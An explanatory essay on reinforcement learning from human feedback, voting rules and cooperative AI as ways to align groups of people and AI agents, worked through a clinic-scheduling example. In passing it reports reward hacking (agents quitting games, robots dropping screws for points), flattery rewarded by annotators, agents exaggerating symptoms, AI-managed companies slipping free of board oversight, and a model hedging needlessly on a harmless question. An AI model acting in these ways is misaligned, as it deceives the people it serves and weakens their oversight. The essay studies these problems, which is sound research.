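# Human Feedback and Cooperative AI as Ways to Align Groups with Human Values

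## How models learn from human feedback, and two kinds of group

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and it became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI said it had used the method to train ChatGPT. Cooperative AI is a research field that studies how AI systems and people with different goals can reach outcomes that are better for all of them. Researchers have proposed both as ways to align a group's behaviour with human values. The group can be people who disagree about what an AI system should do. It can also be a set of AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a calendar or a shared budget to act for someone. The agents' separate actions may together produce an outcome nobody chose.

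Both groups are present in a busy medical clinic. Suppose the calendar is full and several patients call with urgent complaints, each through their own AI agent. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing agent for this sort of work, which books, changes and cancels appointments and refuses to give medical advice. An urgent patient can be seen today only if someone with a routine appointment moves, and people disagree about who that should be. One person would move whoever is least ill, while another would protect anyone who has already waited two months. If the same model runs all the agents, whoever trains it has to settle that disagreement somehow. Even then, the agents would still get in each other's way. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports a simulation of such a clinic in which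 teams with a separate agent for each patient got worse results than one agent that handled every caller.

### From comparisons to a trained model

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher reward. A designer has to specify in advance what earns reward, but for many tasks nobody can. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot. It also describes what has happened when designers tried anyway, including some game-playing agents that learned to quit a game early to avoid a negative score. People who can't write such a rule can usually still tell which of two attempts is better. Two research groups independently built reinforcement learning on such comparisons in 2011, and in 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used them to train neural networks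 on Atari games.

The recipe for language models became standard after *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which only continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators, the people whose judgments become training data. The annotators first wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This produced a starting model whose outputs were at least attempts to answer the question.

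Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, an annotator ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A single ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

The next step turns these comparisons into a reward model, a function that gives each answer a number. The team took a language model, removed the last layer, which produces words, and trained what remained to output a single score r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

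P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that the annotator prefers A. That chance rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher than B, 88% if it scores 2 points higher, and 95% if it scores 3 points higher. Adding 10 to every score would change none of these figures, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

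Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average loss over all comparisons. The loss on each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below.

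The formula doesn't include who made each choice. Suppose 73 of 100 comparisons favour A. This could be because every annotator leans mildly towards A and sometimes wavers, or because 73 people firmly want A and 27 firmly want B. Both situations produce a gap of 1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the second situation, fitting the reward model amounts to holding an election under something close to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

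The last step changes the language model itself. It answers prompts (about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this goes wrong. The reward model is only an estimate fitted to a limited set of answers, and some padded or peculiar answers will score well by mistake. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They maximise

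average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The policy π is the model in training, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible answer y to a prompt x, and π₀ is the starting model. The average runs over prompts from the training set and the answers π gives to them. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the answers that π gives, and it is zero when the two models are identical. A larger β penalizes this divergence more heavily, which keeps the model closer to π₀.

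This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The trained model's behaviour depends heavily on β. Suppose the starting model has only two answers to a prompt, A and B, which it gives equally often, and A scores 1 point higher. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 73% of the time, the same share as in the annotators' choices. With β = 0.5, the share is 88%. With β = 0.1, the model gives B only about once in 22,000 tries. If the 27% who chose B were a group that consistently prefers it, the model now almost never gives their answer, even though their judgments went into the data in the same way as everyone else's. Real training only approximates this solution, but Halpern and colleagues also warn that a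 small gap in reward can shift a large amount of probability when the penalty is weak.

Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is some evidence that the model had learned more than the tastes of 40 people, though both sets of contractors came from the same vendors.

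Developers have since changed this method in several ways. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It uses the solution above in reverse, so that the ratio between π and π₀ serves as the score, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that developers can then train the language model on the comparisons with a simple loss function. AI feedback replaces the human annotator with another language model, largely because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI one less than a cent, and adds as a rule of thumb that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data is consistent but has a lot of bias. A written constitution, which Anthropic introduced as a training technique in 2022, gives the AI judge a list of principles to apply when choosing between two answers. The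 model in training also uses the principles to criticise and revise its own drafts. People still have to write the principles, and may also disagree about what they should be.

RLHF is also now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training. Since late 2024, developers have put a fast-growing share of computing power into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, which need no annotator. They still use preference training for qualities that can't be checked automatically, such as tone, tact and the handling of harmful requests.

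### What the comparisons measure

An annotator's choice is limited evidence of what people want, and it could reflect several things. In the patient example, an instruction is what the patient tells the agent to do, such as book an appointment on Tuesday. A preference is a ranking of options, such as Tuesday over Thursday, which the patient may hold without ever stating it. Approval is a favourable judgment of something the agent has done, and a patient can easily approve of a soothing message that later proves false. Interests are what would make the patient's life go better. A patient with chest pain has an interest in going to an emergency department, even while insisting on Tuesday. Values are people's standards for what is good or fair, for strangers as well as themselves, such as the conviction that the sickest should go first.

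The feedback RLHF records is closest to approval, usually from a third party. The annotators for InstructGPT were not the customers who had sent in most of the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that an annotator might misread what a customer had meant. The rankings also depended on the annotators' instructions. The team prioritized helpfulness to the user for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness for the final evaluation. An annotator who followed both sets of instructions could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

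The team said that its procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular set of people, mostly the annotators and the researchers who instructed them. It did not claim to have captured human values in any broader sense. Later systems draw on more people and more kinds of data, but it still takes a separate argument to show that the answer these people preferred accords with human values.

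### One or many people, one or many systems

Aligning an AI system means making it act according to what people intend or value. Aligning a group can mean two things. One is making a system serve many people who disagree, which requires deciding whose judgments count and how to combine them. The other is keeping many AI agents aligned when they act together, which is hard even if one person owns all the agents and knows exactly what they want. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) sorts situations into four cases, by whether one or many people hand over a task and whether one or many AI systems take it on.

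| | One AI system | Many AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One person** | A patient asks one assistant to find an appointment | A programmer sets a team of coding agents to work on one program |
| **Many people** | A clinic runs one agent that handles every caller | Each patient has an agent, and all the agents share one calendar |

RLHF is formally a method for one person and one system, since its formulas contain one reward and one policy. In practice it has always served many people, because many annotators supply the judgments and a great many users live with the result. It is less suited to settings with many systems. Lambert explains that standard RLHF treats each prompt and its answer as a complete episode, and the answer does not affect which prompt comes next. At the clinic, however, every booking by one agent changes the calendar that the next agent finds.

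In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose which service to send their requests to. In some groups all nine agents received the same number in their prompts, while in others each received a different one. Both arrangements used exactly the same numbers and prompts and differed only in how the agents were grouped. With two of the models, Sol and Gemini, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both arrangements, but the groups wasted less capacity when their members received different numbers. Examining these agents one at a time would therefore have shown almost no difference between the groups that wasted less capacity and those that wasted more.

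A road-choice experiment, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), found that agents given the same warning kept avoiding a road that was in fact the emptier one. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, but no agent did. Two other model families also leaned towards avoidance, though less rigidly. Avoiding a road after a warning is sensible for one driver, but it became a problem when all the agents did it.

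### When each does well and all do badly

Game theory has names for these situations. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Self-interested players may settle on an equilibrium that is bad for all of them. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. In the original story, the police hold two suspects apart and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Two agents, each seeking the same early appointment for its patient, face a similar choice between describing the symptoms honestly and exaggerating them. The made-up numbers below show how well each patient fares, with the first agent's patient listed first.

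| | Second agent is honest | Second agent exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent is honest** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First agent exaggerates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second agent is honest, the first gets 5 for its patient by exaggerating and 3 by being honest. If the second exaggerates, the first gets 1 by exaggerating and 0 by being honest. The first agent therefore does better by exaggerating whatever the second does, and the same is true for the second. When both exaggerate, the clinic can no longer tell who is really ill, and each patient gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have got if both agents had been honest. Mutual exaggeration is the only Nash equilibrium in the table. A social dilemma is any situation in which two or more parties each gain by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. Feedback from patients could make the problem worse, since a patient who judges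 an agent by the appointment it secured will reward exaggeration.

Some failures involve no selfishness. If the two agents can choose between two equally good free slots, there are two equilibria in which both patients get an appointment, one for each way of dividing the slots. The agents only have to avoid picking the same slot, which is hard for two copies of one model looking at the same calendar. In the experiment with nine agents, eight requests could succeed, but agents that chose independently, all with the same probabilities, could expect at most 7.40 successes. To do better, they needed some way to act differently from one another.

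Researchers hold four different views on how to align a group's conduct with human values. Some take human feedback as the foundation and expect most of the progress to come from better ways of collecting and using it. Others hold that when people disagree, developers need an explicit and openly chosen rule for combining their judgments. Many in cooperative AI regard cooperation among AI systems as a separate problem that remains even after developers have trained each system well on its own. A fourth camp treats human and machine as players in a cooperative game called an assistance game. The two share a goal that only the human knows, and the machine has to learn it while helping.

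## The view that human feedback is the foundation

Supporters of human feedback argue that people can often recognise good behaviour they couldn't specify, such as a reply to a frightened patient that is both kind and honest. If a model can learn the pattern behind many human choices between answers, developers can train it to act on human values without anyone having to define those values first.

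The plan depends on the reward model generalising from some thousands of human judgments to give sensible scores to millions of answers that no person will ever read. Supporters expect faults at first, but they think the same method can fix most of them, because a person who sees a model misbehave can mark that behaviour down, and the next round of training will make it rarer.

### The founding experiments

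Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried this on simulated robots and Atari games. They hid each task's true reward, such as the game score, from the learning program. The program had to learn the task only from the judgments of people, mostly contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of it. The contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. A typical judgment took three to five seconds.

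These programs practise for hundreds or thousands of hours, so nobody could have scored every moment. The team trained a reward model on the comparisons and used its predictions as the program's reward. While the program practised, the contractors judged new clips of its behaviour, and the team kept updating the reward model. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's behaviour.

The reward model predicted a reward for each moment of a clip, and the sum of these rewards was the clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula. The team also allowed for human error by assuming that a contractor answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance of choosing the better clip cannot exceed 95%, however large the gap in scores.

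On eight robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human judgments were also compared with those of a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, the human judgments ranged from half as efficient as the simulated ones to equally efficient, except on one task where they were better. On that task, people were asked to favour a robot that stood upright, and their judgments guided its learning better than a hand-written bonus for standing upright.

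The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the program learned a good deal in most of the seven games, but in Qbert it never beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggested that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch. If so, people know good behaviour when they see it only if they see enough of it. A one-second clip may be too short to judge play in Qbert, and someone who sees only one agent's booking may be unable to judge how a clinic's whole calendar is being run.

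A backflip experiment is better evidence for the idea, because it's not clear how anyone would write a reward for a backflip. The team taught a simulated one-legged robot to flip, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. This time, however, the researchers did the judging themselves, and they knew how the algorithm worked.

InstructGPT applied learning from human feedback to areas where people disagree more than they do about what counts as a backflip. Its annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which was not unusually low. Researchers in an earlier project on summarising text agreed about 73% of the time, and contractors who supplied no training data for InstructGPT and took no screening test agreed 77.3% of the time.

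Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model generalises from some people to others. They divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the group left out and 72.4% of those made by the groups they were trained on. Both figures are close to the rate at which annotators agreed with each other, so there was little room to do better. This supports the claim about generalisation, but only within a narrow pool of people, since most of the annotators were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia and all of them followed instructions written by the same researchers.

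On tasks where it should have used only the text supplied, the trained model made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. But when told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3, because it had learned to follow bad instructions as well as good ones. The team found no improvement on tests of social bias. The main training run for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

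### Repairing faults

Both projects ran into problems and fixed some of them. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons for the game Pong at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the program learns. At OpenAI, reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data.

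InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about uncertain matters. They proposed collecting more feedback, on prompts that people had chosen to bring out the model's worst behaviour.

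Somebody had to notice each of these faults before it could be fixed. Endless rallies and indestructible pumpkins are easy to spot, but annotators sometimes can't see a fault, or they like it, as they often do with flattery. More feedback of the same kind then makes the fault worse. The claim that the method can be repaired therefore needs evidence that people will still spot faults when models do work that is hard to check. Ouyang and colleagues admitted that improving current models does not directly address problems that arise only with systems more capable than people. They pointed to one early attempt to address such problems, in which researchers used human feedback to train models to summarise whole books.

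### Human feedback in 2026

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls RLHF the dominant technique for aligning language models after their initial training. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers depend heavily on it but disclose little about how they use it.

The companies' own documents describe a mixture of methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that training after the initial stage was meant to make the assistant's behaviour fit the values in Claude's constitution. Anthropic also hires people through data-work platforms to choose between outputs, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Human judgments are therefore one means of pursuing the aims set by the constitution.

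OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls it a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) reported alignment improvements ranging from the mix of data used in initial training to the way answers were graded during reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because OpenAI made changes at so many stages, the gain cannot be credited to human comparisons alone.

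Human feedback can also become very indirect. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, has a stage named RLHF in which an existing reward model supplies every reward. The team took prompts from a public collection of human preferences but did not train on the preferences themselves. Any human judgment that reaches the new model at this stage comes through the data behind the reward model. The team also wrote a rule that lowers positive scores for overlong answers, the kind of manual fix that learning from judgments was supposed to make unnecessary.

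So human feedback can't be the foundation in the sense of supplying most of the training signal. Supporters can still make the weaker claim that the other signals depend on it. An AI judge is useful to the extent that it judges as people would, and people have to decide whether a model applies its constitution as intended. A checkable reward can show whether code runs, but not whether the model should have helped with the request. The claim is plausible, but it requires the substitutes to stay close to the human judgments they replace, and developers can check this only by continuing to ask people.

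### Asking more people

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that forty contractors can't represent everyone who uses a model, and that no system could match everyone's preferences at once. To save money, they had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each, which hid many of the disagreements. An obvious next step is to ask more people from more places.

OpenAI tried this in a project described in *Collective alignment* (2025). The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the right behaviour is a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, gave reasons and wrote their own criteria for judging the answers.

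To find out whether these people agreed with the Model Spec without asking them to read it, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers by following the Spec, then compared its rankings with theirs. The rankings matched about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

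The team then used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a reasoning model suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher caught some things the automated method missed, including how people would want a model to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method could handle far more responses.

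Some proposals clarified ambiguous wording where participants agreed with what the Spec intended. Others would have changed its principles. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others, and declined the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. Its internal reviewers considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. They were also less willing to change rules to which the Spec gives more authority.

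Some of the 80% agreement may come from the model's earlier training on data about human preferences rather than from the Spec it applied. OpenAI acknowledged that this training probably affected how the model interpreted the rules. The participants only gave advice, and OpenAI decided how to use it. OpenAI didn't take the final proposals back to them, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised the proposals as their own.

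Wider input would justify the hopes placed in it if it changed how models behave and the people consulted endorsed the change. Even then, some of them would have wanted something else. OpenAI's answer is to let users personalise their models and perhaps, in future, to offer several sets of defaults. That works well for a chatbot's tone or its willingness to write graphic fiction, but it doesn't help the clinic, where patients share one calendar and a rule about whose appointment gets moved has to apply to all of them.

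### Giving many agents a goal in words

Another extension deals with training several agents together, where designers have to write a reward for each one. This is harder than writing a reward for a single agent. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of robots assembling furniture in a warehouse. The designer has to decide how much credit each robot gets when two of them lift a tabletop, and after weeks of adjustment the robots may still learn to earn points by repeatedly picking up and dropping the same screw. Each robot also changes the conditions the others face as it learns, so a reward that produces cooperation early in training may stop doing so later.

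One proposal is for people to state the goal in ordinary language. A language model would turn a sentence such as "minimize collisions while maximizing throughput" into a reward function, then revise the function based on how the agents behave. People could read and approve the sentence, which they can't easily do with a page of numerical weights. The same sentence could also apply to 2 robots or to 20.

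This extends human feedback only loosely. Su and colleagues think that collecting comparisons from people would take too much labour for many agents and complicated tasks. They instead rely on language models having already absorbed human preferences from text, and cite RLHF as evidence that preferences can shape a model's behaviour.

Su and colleagues' best evidence comes from EUREKA, an earlier system in which GPT-4 wrote reward functions for 29 simulated robotics tasks. Its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks. However, such results come mainly from agents trained alone. The researchers acknowledge that direct demonstrations with several agents are still limited and propose five experiments to provide more, starting with a comparison between rewards written by language models and by experts.

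They also recognise that an instruction to cooperate could mean sharing resources, keeping out of each other's way or actively helping, and that two language models might turn it into quite different rewards. For the idea to work, the rewards would have to remain effective when the wording or the model changes, and agents trained on them would have to coordinate at least as well as agents with expert-written rewards. Conflicts of interest are a harder test, because an agent working for one patient at a clinic has a reason to make that patient sound urgent even when the shared goal is as clear as "See the most urgent patients first".

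### Faithful assistants as negotiators

Perhaps the group problem becomes easier once each person has an assistant that does what they want. Such an assistant could warn its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, that a contest is likely to end badly for everyone. It could also look for a deal the other side might accept and help draft it. People already manage many conflicts through contracts, laws and treaties. On this view, conflicts among well-aligned AI systems would be much like existing human conflicts, and better advice should make them easier to settle.

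The main dispute is about competition. In one scenario, many companies hand their management to AI systems. At first, each board meets regularly with its system to check that it still does what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so one board after another drops them, although each would prefer that everyone kept them. The companies end up pursuing growth in ways that none of their owners would have chosen. Critics of the focus on individual assistants see this as a failure of bargaining, because each system did what its board told it to do but the boards had no agreement with one another.

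Defenders reply that a system is not aligned if it keeps its board happy from day to day while moving further from what the board really wants. A faithful system would have explained to the board where its actions were leading. They add that companies accept less faithful systems because these are faster or cheaper, so research that makes faithful systems competitive also reduces the pressure to accept less faithful ones. Governments, they argue, would have faithful advisers too. A few powerful states could force a slowdown, and would have every reason to do so if they understood that the alternative was their own destruction.

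This reply is strong against scenarios in which nobody foresees the disaster, but weaker when everyone foresees it and still can't avoid it. For example, the two agents in the previous section's prisoner's dilemma might each be perfectly faithful to a patient who cares only about getting an early appointment. Both agents could see that mutual honesty would be better for both patients, but discussing it wouldn't remove either agent's reason to exaggerate.

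Enforcement changes the result. Suppose the clinic checks some claims against medical records and penalises exaggeration. Exaggerating earns an extra 2 points against an honest rival and an extra 1 against another exaggerator. If the expected penalty is more than 2 points, honesty is the better choice in both cases. With a penalty of 10 points, the clinic would have to catch more than one exaggeration in five. The assistants could help by proposing this arrangement and persuading their patients to accept it, but somebody else has to run the checks.

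The result also depends on whether the assistants follow their users' instructions or their users' values. If both patients believe that the sickest should go first, and their assistants act on that belief rather than the instruction to get an early slot, neither assistant will exaggerate and the dilemma disappears. Human feedback would then have to capture people's values, which is more than it usually does.

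Small errors also matter. An assistant that acts as its principal would want in 99.99% of decisions will still fail to do so in about 100 out of every million. Those errors may be tolerable if they are scattered and people can correct them, but not if competition pushes them all in the same direction.

Stefan Torges (2021) argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that even successfully aligned systems could fail to reach a bargain, with catastrophic results. To answer this objection, defenders of the view would have to show that faithful assistants reach agreements their principals could not have reached without them, and that those agreements hold when one side could gain by breaking them.

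## The view that disagreement among people needs an explicit rule

Whatever rule the clinic adopts for moving appointments, some patients will think it is wrong and still have to live with it. Supporters of an explicit rule think those patients should at least be able to find out how the developers settled the matter and argue for a different approach.

Proponents of this view start from the claim that developers already settle such disagreements, usually without noticing. Averaging two annotators' choices into one score removes some of the error when they disagree because one of them misread the question, but when they disagree because they value different things, it determines how much each annotator's values count. Nobody chose the rule for this purpose, which is close to a Borda count.

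Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued for an explicit rule for handling disagreement in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), written after a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. They want developers to borrow from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules and other ways to combine individual preferences. They expect the resulting systems to be fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect better answers on questions of fact, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important.

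### The same ballots, different winners

Suppose 23 people rank three rules for the clinic. Under rule A, the clinic moves the patient who is least ill. Under rule B, it moves whoever booked most recently, and under rule C, it asks for a volunteer. The numbers come from an example by Conitzer and colleagues, who labeled the options only with letters.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
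|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C with 6. Four of C's supporters then go to A and two go to B, so A wins by 12 to 11. The ranked pairs method uses head-to-head contests. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These results form a circle, known as a majority cycle. Ranked pairs breaks the circle by ignoring the narrowest victory, A's over B, so B wins.

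All three are well-known voting methods, and each produces a different winner from the same ballots. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method is perfect. He considered methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. Such a method makes one person a dictator if it meets two conditions: the group prefers A to B whenever everyone does, and its ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two. Designers usually give up the second condition, so the group's choice between A and B may depend on what people think of C.

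For a chatbot, it may then matter which other answers the annotators saw. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with a group choosing a restaurant, where 52% prefer the Chinese one and 48% the Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If its supporters split evenly between the floors and the option with the most first places wins, the group goes to the Indian restaurant. Language models often produce near-duplicate answers, so a rule for combining feedback should give the same result however many copies of an answer are on the list. The Borda count badly violates this requirement.

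### From ballots to a trained model

Conitzer and colleagues suggest replacing hired annotators with a sample of the affected population, as in citizens' assemblies, or with representatives elected by that population. Small children can't rank chatbot answers, so somebody would have to speak for them.

The next decision is what kind of feedback to ask for. Good feedback is easy to give, reveals what the person values, and can be used in training. Comments in an open text box meet the first two requirements, but they could not be used in training with the methods of 2024. Conitzer and colleagues propose that people might choose their own format, with a language model translating their comments into ratings.

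People may also exaggerate. Suppose three annotators rate an answer from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. If the developers use the average, the first annotator can report 0 and pull the result down from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 they believe is right. If the developers use the median, the result is 6 either way, so exaggerating doesn't help. But every reasonable voting rule gives someone a reason to misreport in some situations.

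Reinforcement learning from collective human feedback, or RLCHF, adds an explicit vote to this process. In the simpler version, each member of a jury ranks the same set of answers. A voting rule that the developers chose in advance combines these rankings into one, and the reward model learns from the result. The remaining steps are the same as in ordinary RLHF. The main drawback is cost, since a jury of nine means paying for nine rankings where InstructGPT's developers usually paid for one.

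In the other version, the vote happens later. A model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. The developers then list profiles that match the affected population, predict a rating for each, and combine the predictions into the reward. This can correct for an unrepresentative pool of annotators. If people over 70 make up 10% of the annotators but 30% of the patients, the developers can still give them 30% of the weight. The correction is only as good as the predictions, though, and the older patients never see the answers rated on their behalf.

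Conitzer and colleagues also describe a design without reinforcement learning, in which simulated voters elect the best answer to each prompt and the language model learns to imitate the winners. The election could even take place each time a user asks a question.

### Protecting the smaller group

Some rules require a record of which group gave each answer. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example with two groups of equal size. One values A at 1, B at ½ and C at 0, while the other values A at 0, B at ½ and C at 1. If developers pool the comparisons, every pair comes out at 50–50 and B looks no better than the others. If they keep the groups separate, a rule that maximises the lowest group's value picks the compromise, B, which gives both groups ½, whereas A or C would give one group 0. A rule that multiplies the two values also picks B, but one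 that adds them ranks all three options equally, since each totals 1.

Often nobody has recorded the groups. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, try to discover them from the choices. Their method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then refits each reward model to its own annotators, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. The language model's training then aims to maximise

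min over groups u of [average of r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r_u is the reward model for group u. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the model in that group's favour.

The team first measured the problem by using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 70% of the second group's choices. When the first group was ten times larger, that figure fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing, while accuracy for the first group was 72%.

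The model trained with the new method beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. Training with a single reward fitted to the ten-to-one mixture gave 55% and 45%. But the team ran its grouping method on groups of equal size, so the closer comparison is with a single reward fitted to equal groups, which gave 56% and 52%. The remaining advantage is modest for a test with 50 instructions in which GPT-4 was also the judge.

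To protect the worst-off group, the algorithm has to compare one group's reward with another's, but scores have meaning only relative to other scores in the same reward model. Developers therefore have to decide what counts as zero for each group, and this decision can determine which group the algorithm protects. The rule also gives a group of 5 people the same claim to protection as a group of 5,000.

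Another option is to train a separate policy for each group. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups that weigh the same values differently, but tests the method only in synthetic environments.

### Keeping the disagreement

All these methods sort people into groups, and people don't always fit. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. They propose using an ensemble instead, which is a small set of reward models, each with a weight. The weights only have to match the votes, so nobody needs to know which annotators hold which view. If 73% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the reward models that score A higher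 should have 73% of the total weight.

The team trains the first reward model on the vote shares and the next on the first one's errors, then adjusts the weights and repeats the process. They also prove that the ensemble doesn't have to grow with the population. Reaching an average squared error of ε takes a number of reward models roughly proportional to 1/ε.

The researchers tested ensembles of up to eight reward models on four datasets, in one of which scores from other models replaced human votes. They compared each ensemble's average error with the lowest that any single ranking of the answers could achieve. A single ranking has to treat a 73–27 split as 100–0, so its squared error on that pair is at least 0.27², or about 0.07. In many cases, ensembles of just two to four models had a lower average error than the best single ranking. The researchers used the reward models only to rank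 existing answers and did not train a language model on each, so the experiment doesn't show how a group of chatbots trained that way would behave.

An ensemble still does not settle what a user should see. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralistic alignment, which means designing a model to represent several human points of view instead of one average. Suppose someone asks a chatbot who should give up an appointment for an urgent patient.

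An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public regards as acceptable. Somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable, and if they make the range too wide, the model will present a fringe view as one side of a balanced debate.

A steerable model answers from the perspective the user asks for, such as that of a particular religion or school of ethics. Its developers have to decide which perspectives to allow, and the model may answer with a stereotype if the user asks for a broad label such as a nationality.

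A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population would. If 60% of that population would move the least ill patient, the model recommends this 60% of the time. This works well for simulating an opinion survey but less well for an advice line, where callers with the same question would get different answers. The model also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

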